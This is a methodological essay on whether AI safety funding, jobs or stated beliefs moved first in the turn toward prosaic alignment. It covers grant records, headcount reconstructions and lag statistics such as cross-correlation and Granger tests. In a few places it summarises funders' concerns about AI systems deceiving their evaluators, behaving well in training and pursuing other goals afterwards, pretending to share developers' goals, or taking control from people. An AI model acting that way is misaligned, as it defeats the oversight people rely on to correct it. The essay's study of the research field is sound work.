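Multi-year grants distort the yearly totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI over five years. Recording the full amount in 2021 dates the decision correctly, but recording $2.2 million in each year better describes what the centre had to spend. A few large grants also dominate the totals. According to the *Overview*, Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but its median was about $257,000. Counting the grants in each research direction is therefore a useful check on the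 dollar totals.

The hardest step is deciding which research direction a grant supported. Many grants, such as the $4 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, are for "general support", which the recipient can spend as it chooses. MIRI's grants are also hard to classify because MIRI had both a theoretical and a machine-learning agenda. One solution is to build two series, one using only grants with a stated topic and the other also dividing general support according to what each recipient published at the time. If the shift appears at different dates in the two series, researchers can't determine from these records when it happened.

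### One call for proposals, from draft to award

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning, the kind of machine learning that trains large neural networks. Nearly every stage of this call for proposals has a public date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy asks for comments on a draft |
| 28 October 2021 | It publishes the call |
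| 10 January 2022 | Applications close |
| Late March 2022 | It expects to finish making decisions |
| April 2022 | Official date of the awards |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), links to an online shop's page for Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The link contains a timestamp from the search that produced it, which converts to 3 August 2021, so the passage containing the link can't be older than that. The publication date comes from the LessWrong version, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021).

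About eight months passed between the draft and the awards. When Open Philanthropy asked readers of the Alignment Forum to comment on the draft, it said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions, which suggests that it had chosen them before it shared the draft.

ChatGPT can't have prompted a call for applications that closed more than ten months before its release. The InstructGPT results can't have either, since OpenAI announced them in late January 2022, after the call had closed. Earlier experiments might have prompted it.

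### What the funder said it believed

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the section of the draft on alignment risk, warned that it might not represent the whole organisation's views. They thought that later this century AI could plausibly do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people, and that it might be technically difficult to build powerful systems whose objectives people could trust. The call focused on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks, which is close to the premise of prosaic alignment.

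They were much less definite about tractability. Their four research directions were measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. They wrote that work on these "could" help, and described several ways training by human feedback might fail, such as a system deceiving its evaluators, or behaving well in training and pursuing something else afterwards. The coding rules for researchers' writing would classify this text as not stating whether prosaic work would bring substantial progress. A funder can reasonably pay for research to find out whether it would.

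One of the directions was partly meant to change beliefs. Beckstead and Bergal hoped that measuring risks would allow "stronger arguments for worrying about certain risks". If that worked, money would pay for experiments, and the evidence from them would change people's minds. The records would show the money first, even though people changed their minds because of the evidence.

Researchers also influenced the funder. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, who both worked on AI safety, helped write two of the detailed descriptions of research directions. Some researchers therefore already favoured at least these two directions before Open Philanthropy offered to fund them.

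The call also affected what applicants wrote, because they had to explain how their project would help with the failures Beckstead and Bergal described or otherwise make AI systems less likely to take control from people. The funder promised to examine the answers critically. An academic who had never mentioned these risks would have had a good reason to start. Coders should mark any statement from a grant application, or from a paper that grew out of one, because it is weak evidence of what the author believed before the call.

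### Three totals for the same awards

Open Philanthropy has changed its page about the awards at least twice. The earliest version, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives a total of $14,459,002. A later version, which mentions a March 2024 update, gives $15,700,072. The copy on Good Ventures' site, updated again in May 2025, gives $16,604,737 but keeps April 2022 as the award date. A dataset built from the newest copy would therefore show $2.1 million more for April 2022 than one built from the earliest version.

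The list of recipients changed too. The first version named 24 people, four of them without an institution. The second version dropped those four and added three university researchers, and the third added one more. A historian who saw only the latest version would conclude that every named recipient worked at a university or research institute. None of the versions explains the changes, so an investigator should use the archived copy closest to the award and record its date.

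Even the first version gives only one total for all 24 recipients, so readers can't tell from the page how much money went to each research direction. Seven recipients worked on human feedback, seven on truthful and honest AI, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and two on other topics.

### Why published totals disagree

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety differ enormously, mostly because they cover different things.

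*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) reports the results of a few hours spent sorting Open Philanthropy's published grants. Excluding policy work and evaluations, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 percent in two years. The analyst classified most grants by name alone and acknowledged mistakes.

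Leaving out evaluations greatly lowers the 2024 total, because they made up 68 percent of the $28 million in technical grants that the analyst found for that year. Most of those grants came from a single call for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Evaluations are also prosaic work, and AE Studio's respondents had just ranked them near the top. Adding back about $19 million of evaluation grants brings the 2024 total to roughly $30 million. The fall since 2022 is then closer to half, though it would be somewhat larger if the 2022 figure also included evaluations.

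Multi-year grants explain some of the remaining fall. The 2021 call accounts for about a quarter of the 2022 total if the analyst used the $15.7 million version of the page and counted all of it. If the recipients spent that money evenly over two years from April 2022, about $5.9 million would belong to 2022, $7.8 million to 2023 and $2 million to 2024. The totals would then be $52.3 million for 2022 and $51.3 million for 2023, so the first year's fall would almost disappear. The 2024 total would still be only about $13 million.

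| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | Open Philanthropy's published technical grants, without evaluations |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | The same |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, according to the *Overview* |
| 2024 | $10.8 million | Projected technical grants, without evaluations |
| 2024 | $28 million | Technical grants found during 2024, with evaluations |
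| 2024 | $168 million | The funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | About $40 million | Planned spending on one technical call |
| 2025 | $351 million | Commitments, defined as for 2024 |
| 2025 | $409 million | Published grants from two of the funder's programmes |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments, defined as for 2024 |

The two figures for 2023 are closer than they should be. If both were right, Open Philanthropy would have spent less than $3 million that year on AI policy and evaluations combined. More likely, the two analysts defined AI safety differently or used the grants database at different times.

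In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million within five months, or considerably more if it received enough good applications. Nearly all the areas concerned current machine-learning systems, such as experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals. The call also allowed some theoretical work, including on which solutions training tends to favour. The plan is good evidence of when the funder was interested, but the $40 million shouldn't be included in a series of awards because it was only planned spending.

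The larger figures come from the funder, Coefficient Giving, whose president, Emily Oehlsen, reported the commitments in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Her figures use the same definition for 2024 and 2025, and by that measure funding roughly doubled. Comparing the analyst's $10.8 million for 2024 with Manifund's $409 million for 2025 would instead give a 38-fold increase.

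Recent public records are also badly incomplete. In the autumn of 2026, the two programmes that Manifund follows listed $287 million in grants for the year so far, less than the $352 million that Oehlsen says her organisation committed in August alone. The missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Totals for past years also change. The 2025 figure for one of the programmes fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because the funder had changed the date or category of some grants.

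Forecasts are even less reliable. The bulletin's forecast of 2026 giving by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, fell from $350 million in an earlier version to $200 million in the November version. Manifund also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Adding such forecasts together risks more double counting, because Coefficient Giving now directs other people's money as well as its main funder's. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts the amount from other donors at over $200 million that year, across all causes. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving expects to give $2 billion in 2026, including grants for global health and animal welfare.

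These large totals came after most of the turn to prosaic alignment. The estimates for the years when research was changing direction are older and rougher. The *Overview* cites about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million for spending by effective altruists in 2019. The 2017 figure can't include all of the $30 million that, by Ngo's count, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI that year. Including or excluding that grant changes the 2017 total more than any other decision about the data.

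### Grants wait for staff

A fall in grants may mean that a funder has lost interest, or just that it has too few staff to read applications. In a 2023 comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote that she was the only person at the organisation who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She had started making grants in November 2022 and had avoided open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

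Cotra also spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX funding. In a grants database, the resulting grants would look like new support for safety research just after ChatGPT's release. Some of them probably replaced earlier funding, so a series that counted both the FTX promise and the replacement would count the same project twice.

Staffing continued to limit grants. Peter Favaloro, who was building a second technical team at Open Philanthropy, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had constrained its technical grantmaking too much for a year or two. He said it had hired several junior grantmakers and expected to publish an open call within months. On this account, the fall in 2023 and 2024 and the recovery in 2025 partly follow the number of grantmakers. The supply of projects was also a limit, since Favaloro said the funder had found surprisingly few excellent ones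 that were ready to start.

A shortage of grantmakers was still delaying grants after the expansion. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. His team had also closed a call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside other work.

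A commenter doubted this. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions after temporary staff investigate for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet his organisation's standard, and some were waiting for a review. His answer shows that a funder partly chooses its capacity, because it could spend faster with the same staff if it lowered its standards. A year with few grants is therefore weak evidence that a funder's beliefs have changed, though it is some evidence of how urgent the funder thought the work was.

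The delay between decision and award has also changed. The 2021 call took about eight months from draft to award. In 2026, according to Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. An open call takes longer than a single grant, but Coefficient Giving had also cut the number of people who must approve a grant. Awards would therefore seem to catch up with beliefs in later years even if the timing between beliefs and funding decisions had stayed the same. An investigator should record the number of grantmakers and the usual processing time for each year alongside the grant amounts.

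### Salaries and computing inside companies

No grants database covers what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The *Overview* estimates this spending by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and other costs. Its estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture is about $32 million a year in total, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That is about 70 percent of its figure for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023.

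The estimate is probably low. It assumes that Anthropic had between 10 and 40 safety researchers and OpenAI between 5 and 20, and it doesn't count computing costs separately, although experiments on large models can be expensive. Companies also can't cleanly separate safety spending from product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was an alignment method that also made chatbots easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count its cost as either.

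If money changed what researchers said or worked on, an offer of a permanent job at OpenAI or Anthropic seems more likely to have done it than a small grant. The *Overview* puts the median salary at $290,000 for OpenAI and $360,000 for Anthropic, while the median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $25,000.

Because this spending is missing, any comparison that uses only grants favours the evidence account. Suppose companies expanded their safety teams in 2019, researchers became more favourable to prosaic work in 2020, and foundations followed with grants in 2021. Judging by the grant records, beliefs would seem to have changed a year before the money arrived, when in fact company money had arrived a year before beliefs changed. So finding that beliefs changed before grants did would not rule out the incentive account.

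### Two ways to count the same jobs

Headcounts could fill some of this gap, since they include company staff. The most widely used are Stephen McAleese's. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the technical AI safety field at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, and his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 600. He listed organisations and estimated the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

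McAleese made each estimate in the year it describes. His graphs of earlier years are much less reliable, because he calculated them from each organisation's founding date and current size. The 2025 version assumes that every organisation has always been its current size, while the older version assumed that each grew steadily from almost nothing. If a group started in 2015 and had ten staff in 2025, it would have ten staff in 2015 under the newer method and one under the older method.

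McAleese acknowledged the problem when a commenter who had been in the field in 2015 said that the figure for that year looked too high. He gave the example of Google DeepMind, which has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, under the newer method.

Applying both methods to the 2025 list shows how much the choice between them matters. In the steady-rise column below, each organisation starts with one person and adds the same number of people every year until it reaches its listed size.

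| Year | Present size since founding | Steady rise | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30 |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | About 50 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | Between 100 and 300 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

The two methods use the same list of organisations but give different dates for the field's growth. By the newer method, the field passed half its 2025 size in 2022 and reached 64 percent that year. By the older method, it had reached only 26 percent in 2022 and did not pass half until 2024. Because ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, the newer method would lead a reader to conclude that most of the jobs came before it, and the older method that most came afterwards.

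The steady rise is closer to the other estimates up to 2021, although some of those are rough recollections. The newer method adds 110 people in 2021, including 40 at Anthropic, which started that year, but McAleese's own count for Anthropic in 2022 was only 15. A steady rise is also wrong for some organisations. He listed 25 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2022 and 10 in 2025, and neither method allows for such a fall.

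The two direct counts are safer to compare than the reconstructions, but they don't cover the same people. The 2022 count included about 80 researchers outside the listed organisations, while the 2025 list has almost no independent researchers. Without those 80, the total tripled from 197 to 604 instead of doubling. However, about 140 of the 604 worked at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list. If all 140 had already worked there in 2022, the earlier figure would have been nearly 340 and the growth less than twofold.

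Some published figures are projections rather than counts. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* gives a 2024 estimate of 580 people working on AI safety and governance, calculated by applying 28 percent annual growth to the 2022 total of 400 for a year and a half. The growth rate came from the steady-rise model for technical researchers, so plotting 580 as a new data point would only repeat that model's assumption.

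Using the 2025 list to separate prosaic from theoretical jobs causes a second dating error. McAleese gives each organisation one category, based on its recent work. OpenAI is under language-model safety, with a founding date of 2016, so the newer method gives it 15 people working on language-model safety two years before it released its first GPT model. The list also has only eight people at active agent foundations groups in 2025. It mostly omits theorists who work independently, so their share of the field was probably larger than the list shows.

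### Better records of hiring

Job advertisements are the best evidence of when an employer wanted a particular kind of researcher. They usually have a date and describe the work, and many give a salary, even at companies that publish nothing else about their spending. A series of saved advertisements from DeepMind or OpenAI could show when each began to ask for experience with language models, but not whether anyone took the job. Muehlhauser's organisation extended its 2026 deadline because too few people applied, and he says it routinely hires fewer people than planned.

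Archived staff pages are better for dating the hire. If a person's name is missing from one copy and appears in a later one, the hire falls between the two dates, just as a change of mind falls between two differing statements. These pages need checking, because organisations also list advisers and students, and some update them late. In the autumn of 2026, BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, listed 18 staff on a page that described a team of 20, a few weeks after its chief executive had given the number as 15.

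American non-profits also report their wage spending in their tax returns. Those yearly figures could replace the assumption of steady growth at organisations such as MIRI and Redwood Research. They wouldn't help with companies, but they could show how far each of the two reconstructions is from what the non-profits actually paid.

Fellowships provide some of the clearest dates because each group of fellows starts together. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 estimate recalled about 31 fellows and six mentors at MATS that summer. If a programme publishes its mentors' names, an investigator can sort the fellowship places by research direction and see when prosaic projects became more common. But a fellowship is not a job. In 2023, *There should be more AI safety orgs* set a goal of having half of all MATS fellows hired straight after the programme, and said the field was not close to meeting it.

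The same essay described many experienced machine-learning engineers who understood alignment but couldn't find work in it. If that was typical, employers' funding limited the number of jobs in 2023, and more people already wanted to do the research than employers could pay. A programme that had kept its applications could help date that interest by counting how many people asked to do prosaic work each year, including those it turned away.

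## Estimating which series moved first

Given one dated series for papers and another for grants, an investigator can shift one in time until it best matches the other. If moving the papers two years earlier gives the best fit, the grants led by two years. The method works best on long series that rise and fall several times, but the alignment series are short and mostly rise.

### Sliding one series along another

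*Who Leads Whom* (Shi, Nallapati and colleagues, 2010) uses a standard version of this calculation to test whether new topics in computer science appeared first in grants or in papers. It compares about 17,000 abstracts of successful proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with about 471,000 paper abstracts, nearly all from 1991 to 2008.

They began with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found 150 such groups in the combined collection and estimated what proportion of each abstract belonged to each one. They then calculated each topic's share of each year's papers, and did the same for grants:

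share of topic *k* in year *y* = (sum of topic *k*'s proportions in that year's documents) / (number of documents that year)

If a year had only three papers, and cryptography made up 0.6 of one, 0.3 of another and none of the third, its share for that year would be 0.3.

A topic might take up 1 percent of papers and 3 percent of grants, but only the pattern of rises and falls matters for timing. Shi and colleagues therefore normalised each series by subtracting its average over all years and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of +1 then means that the topic was one standard deviation above its own average. Finally, they calculated the cross-correlation, which measures how well the two series match after a shift of *τ* years:

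C(*τ*) = Σ P(*y* + *τ*) × G(*y*)

Here P is the normalised series for papers, G is the one for grants, and the sum covers every year *y* for which both values exist. Each product is positive when both series are above average or both are below, so C is largest when the peaks and troughs line up. The estimated lag is the *τ* that gives the largest C. If it is positive, grants led, and if it is negative, papers led. (Longer shifts leave fewer years to add up, so the formula tends to favour short lags.)

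Papers led in 49 of the 150 topics, grants led in 67, and the two moved together in 34. Papers were two years ahead in security and cryptography and three years ahead in human-computer interaction, while grants were three years ahead in neural networks. Shi and colleagues concluded that the order depends heavily on the topic. The totals don't show a general tendency for grants to lead, because a split at least as uneven as 67 to 49 would happen about 11 percent of the time if papers and grants were equally likely to lead.

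Some of the 150 lags probably mean nothing. Papers on kernel machines, a family of learning algorithms, became more common while grants for them became rarer. A few topics, such as postdoctoral fellowships, appeared only in the grants. Yet every topic got a result, since 49, 67 and 34 add up to 150. The formula always produces a best shift, even when the two series match poorly at that shift, so the size of the correlation needs to be reported along with the lag.

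The choice of dates also makes grants look earlier relative to papers. Shi and colleagues dated grants by award and papers mostly by journal publication, which in computer science often comes after a conference version. They suggested that grants' three-year lead in neural networks might reflect the NSF's confidence in the field. It might also just reflect how long the papers took to come out. They planned to test the method on pairs with a known order, such as conference and journal papers, but had not yet done so.

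A 2019 study of operations research in China has the same problem. It compared which keywords appeared together in grants and in papers, and found that the grants led by about one to two years. The study was meant to show that grants reveal a field's direction early, since papers take so long to write, review and publish, and for that purpose the cause of the lead doesn't matter. But publication delay alone could produce a lead of that length, so the result doesn't show that money changed the research. The study also found that grants closely resembled the previous year's papers, which would make sense if researchers propose more of what they and their colleagues have just published.

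### Granger's test

Papers often increase this year simply because they increased last year. Granger's test, named after the economist Clive Granger, allows for this by asking whether past grants improve a forecast of papers that already uses past papers. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, describe the usual procedure. The investigator fits this equation, in which Y is papers, X is grants and Q is the number of past years included:

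Y(*t*) = *a* + Σ *α*(*q*) Y(*t* − *q*) + Σ *β*(*q*) X(*t* − *q*) + error, with *q* running from 1 to Q

The investigator then fits the model again without the grant terms and uses an F-test to check whether the errors grew by more than chance would explain. If they did, grants "Granger-cause" papers, which means only that grants help to predict papers. Swapping the two series tests whether papers help to predict grants, and both can be true.

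The test assumes that no unmeasured factor drives both series. A new model that impressed both researchers and funders would break that assumption. The test can also miss fast effects. If a grant changes what people work on within six months, yearly data will often show both changes in the same year. Butler and colleagues note that effects that appear instantaneous are often a sign that measurements are too far apart.

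Short series make the test almost useless. With eight yearly points and one past year in the equation, the test estimates three coefficients from seven years of data. Adding past grants then has to cut the squared error by about two-thirds for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With two past years in the equation, it has to cut the squared error by a factor of 400. With three, there are more coefficients than years, so the test is impossible.

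This problem affects *The Influence of Biomedical Research on Future Business Funding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), which compared papers with US government grants to small businesses on 10,873 biomedical topics. It used 12 yearly data points per topic and lags of up to 11 years, and reported that papers Granger-caused later funding in about 73 percent of topics.

But 12 points allow at most three past years in the equation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used a chi-squared version of the test, which is accurate only for long series. Two 12-point series of random numbers should pass the usual chi-squared version 5 percent of the time, but they pass about 13 percent of the time with one past year in the equation, 31 percent with two and 68 percent with three. So the 73 percent could be mostly noise. A separate cross-correlation measure also favoured papers in about three-quarters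 of topics, but it included lags of 11 years, which leave only one pair of years to compare.

### Dating a single change

Both methods rely on repeated rises and falls. If a field turned only once, there is only one event to match, so it is simpler to date the turn in each series separately and compare the dates. Statisticians call this change-point dating.

Suppose that prosaic work made up 20, 22, 21, 35, 37 and 36 percent of a field's output in six successive half-years. The investigator tries every possible break, calculates the average on each side, and adds up each value's squared distance from the average on its side. The total is 4 for a break after the third half-year, compared with about 173 for a break one half-year earlier and about 150 for one a half-year later, so the change clearly came between the third and fourth half-years.

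Change-point dating will also find a break where there isn't one. If the share had climbed from 10 to 60 percent in equal steps, the best break would still be in the middle. An investigator should therefore check that a break fits the data better than a straight line does. If a straight line fits just as well, the investigator should report that the change was gradual.

Each date also needs a margin of error. If the margin is plus or minus five months for the turn in papers and seven for the turn in grants, and the errors are independent, the margin for the gap between them is √(5² + 7²), or about 8.6 months. A lead of six months would then be indistinguishable from no lead.

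### What happens with eight yearly points

Most published series about alignment are yearly, and few have more than about eight useful points. Shifting one eight-year series by two years against another leaves six pairs of values. With six pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, even if each year is independent of the last. Someone who tries five shifts and keeps the strongest correlation has roughly a 20 percent chance of finding a significant lag between two unrelated series.

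Growth causes a more serious problem, because any two rising series will correlate at almost any lag. In this invented example, growth in papers roughly matches growth in grants two years earlier.

| Year | Grants ($ million) | Growth in grants | Papers | Growth in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 40 | |
| 2 | 12 | 20% | 56 | 40% |
| 3 | 19 | 58% | 72 | 29% |
| 4 | 29 | 53% | 90 | 25% |
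| 5 | 35 | 21% | 140 | 56% |
| 6 | 38 | 9% | 210 | 50% |
| 7 | 50 | 32% | 240 | 14% |
| 8 | 70 | 40% | 280 | 17% |

The next table gives the correlation at each shift, first for the yearly amounts and then for the growth rates. The last column gives the significance threshold for the growth-rate correlations.

| Shift | Yearly amounts | Growth rates | Needed for growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers lead by two years | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
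| Papers lead by one year | 0.96 | −0.37 | 0.81 |
| No shift | 0.96 | −0.65 | 0.75 |
| Grants lead by one year | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Grants lead by two years | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Every lag scores highly when the yearly amounts are compared. The correct lag scores 0.997, and the opposite one, in which papers led by two years, scores 0.991, so a single misdated grant could reverse their order. When growth rates are compared instead, only the correct lag passes.

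Real data would rarely be so clear. The example has only five pairs, because calculating growth rates uses up one year and the shift uses up two more. It works because one series copies the other almost perfectly. If the true correlation were 0.6, which is strong for social data, an investigator would need about 20 independent pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Even long series may not show which moved first. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) compares the popularity of economics topics associated with Nobel prizes with citations to the prizewinning work from 1970 to 2018. It plots the correlation at every lag, which for several topics is very high at or near a lag of zero. Publishing the whole curve is good practice because a sharp peak and a nearly flat line can have the same maximum.

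### Setting money against attention, direction by direction

The most direct attempt to compare funding with research in AI safety is a database posted on LessWrong in 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, papers and grants, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Its creator measured attention to each direction by counting arXiv papers that matched keywords for it. A separate search covered the whole field and counted each paper once.

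| Year | Interpretability papers | Growth | Papers in the whole field | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | | 351 | |
| 2022 | 81 | 17% | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 125 | 54% | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 257 | 106% | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 657 | 156% | 3,813 | 74% |

Interpretability papers grew 9.5-fold over these years, less than the field as a whole, which grew almost 11-fold. Interpretability grew fastest in 2025, a year after the field did. The table covers too few years to test whether one led the other. Five yearly counts give four growth rates, and shifting one series by a year leaves three pairs, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.

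The funding data are even sparser. The database contains $764 million in grants in only 79 entries, or about four for each direction. Some of the largest entries are government budgets. For example, Canada, Australia and the EU account for $66 million of the $97 million under evaluations, and their entries record what governments planned to spend on new institutes.

In the database, interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its grants would have produced at the field's average rate of papers per dollar. The database assigns interpretability only $1.04 million in grants, but at the average rate its papers would have taken about $38 million.

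The ratio of 37 compares totals and uses no dates, so it can't show whether researchers or funders moved first. It would be the same if funders had paid the whole $1.04 million in 2015, before most of the papers existed, or in December 2025, after nearly all of them. The creator describes the ratio as money lagging behind attention, and says more generally that one tends to follow the other by years, but showing a lag would require the dates of the papers and payments. The ratio may still be a reason to fund interpretability.

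The creator also warns that keywords can appear on arXiv later than the work they describe. The phrase "agent foundations" rarely appears in the keyword counts before 2024, ten years after Soares and Fallenstein published their agenda. A lag calculation on that series would show the grants coming years before the research, only because few authors had used the phrase.

### Where the missing interpretability money went

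The ratio of 37 also assumes that the $1.04 million is roughly complete. One grant from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was more than twice that. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner, lists two smaller grants on its site: one from September 2024 (*Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*) and one from September 2023 (*Northeastern University*), whose amount the foundation changed two years later. Nine published grants for interpretability total $6.26 million.

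| Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, for Nora Belrose's work | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, for David Bau's research | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Guide Labs, for tools to diagnose AI errors | $750,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | Good Ventures |
| Northeastern University, earlier support for Bau's research | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
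| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI, for a more interpretable kind of neural network | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, for a researcher in Bau's laboratory | $72,062 | Good Ventures |
| Neel Nanda, for independent research | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |

If Open Philanthropy gave the same amount to all 24 original recipients from the 2021 call, the six who worked on interpretability, including Bau, got about $3.6 million. Adding that would bring interpretability funding to nearly $10 million and cut the ratio from 37 to about 4.

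Counting investment could reverse the result. The database lists $50 million that the interpretability company Goodfire raised from investors, but leaves it out of the grant totals because investors expect a return. That rule is reasonable for accounting, but in a study of incentives it excludes money that can pay researchers' salaries just as a grant can. With the $50 million included, interpretability would have more money than expected from its papers.

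The largest omission is probably company salaries, which no grant record covers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the field with co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Mechanistic interpretability* was one of the database's search terms, so papers like this one raise its count of attention, but its count of money excludes company spending.

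A headcount shows that the gap must be large. *Other interpretability*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on interpretability that doesn't fit into any of the main categories. The database's $1.04 million would pay 30 people less than $35,000 each for a single year, with nothing left for anyone working in the main categories.

None of this gives a corrected ratio, because the database is missing grants for other directions too. It lists $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, while the analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical grants found about $19 million in 2024 alone. Adding the missing grants would change the field's average as well as interpretability's position relative to it.

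### A protocol for the comparison

An investigator with better data could still reach almost any conclusion by choosing among dates, lags and definitions. These five steps limit that freedom.

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Before looking at the data, write down which event dates each series, such as first forum posts for belief and award dates for money. Also write down which texts and grants count as prosaic, which lags to try, and whether to use growth rates or a change point. Then try the method on a pair whose order is known. If it can't tell that preprints come before the conference versions of the same papers, it won't work on beliefs and grants.

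2. **Use monthly data.** Eight years contain 96 months. After taking changes and shifting by two years, 71 pairs remain, and a correlation of about 0.23 is enough for significance if the months are independent. They rarely are, because one busy month tends to follow another, so the real threshold is higher. Many months will also have no grants at all, which makes growth rates impossible to calculate. Grouping the months into quarters leaves 23 pairs and a threshold of about 0.41, still far below the 0.88 needed for yearly growth rates.

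3. **Correct for publication delay.** The delay varies too much to subtract a single number. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) found that Swiss grants led to about one extra article in each of the next three years, with extra preprints from the first year. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) followed US grants that began in 2011 for 14 years. About 35 percent of those from the NSF, and 25 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health, had produced at least half of their papers within the first year. Papers that appear so soon probably report work that started before the grant. Suppose that grants lead preprints by 12 months, and that a preprint appears between 6 and 18 months after its authors choose the project. They could then have chosen it anywhere from six months before the award to six months after.

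4. **Report intervals.** Draw a new sample of texts and grants at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculate the lag. After a thousand repetitions, report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results, along with the correlation at every lag. If the range runs from grants leading by ten months to papers leading by four, the data have not settled the order. Resampling won't reveal classifier errors, which need their own check.

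5. **Rerun under other definitions.** Count grants as well as dollars, and leave out the largest grant, such as the one to OpenAI in 2017. Try forum posts without preprints, and add an estimate of company salaries. If the order changes when a reasonable person could have chosen either definition, report that it changes, and say which choice is responsible.

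## Applying the method to the turn towards prosaic alignment

The table below puts the dated evidence side by side. "Exact" means a record from the time gives the month of an event or a direct count for that year. "Interval" means we know only a range for the date or number, and "unknown" means none of the evidence covers that year.

| Year | Stated beliefs | Grants | Jobs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
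| 2016 | Christiano's essay, 19 November (exact) | $500,000 to MIRI, August (exact) | Unknown | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June (exact) |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy still sceptical of MIRI's research, October (exact) | $30 million to OpenAI, March; $3.75 million to MIRI, October (exact) | 30 to 110 people (interval) | Fewer than 20 papers and posts (interval) |
| 2018 | Amodei's unpublished document on computing power, around this year (interval) | Payments to MIRI under its 2017 grant (interval) | Unknown | Unknown |
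| 2019 | MIRI reports progress but disappointing results, December (exact) | $2.65 million to MIRI, February and November (exact) | MIRI adds eight researchers in two years (interval) | 9 conference safety papers (exact) |
| 2020 | MIRI loses confidence in its newer research (interval) | $7.7 million to MIRI, February (exact) | 50 to 154 people (interval) | 26 (exact) |
| 2021 | Ngo for prosaic work, Yudkowsky against, September (exact) | Call for proposals, October; $8.79 million to Redwood, November (exact) | Under 100 to 264 people (interval) | 31 (exact) |
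| 2022 | Redwood loses confidence in interpretability, late in the year (interval) | Awards from the 2021 call, April (exact) | About 300 people (exact) | 48 (exact) |
| 2023 | MIRI puts policy ahead of research (interval) | $43 million to $46 million from Open Philanthropy (interval) | Unknown | 101 (exact) |
| 2024 | First survey to rank agendas puts theory last, spring (exact) | $168 million in commitments (exact) | Unknown | 370 (exact) |
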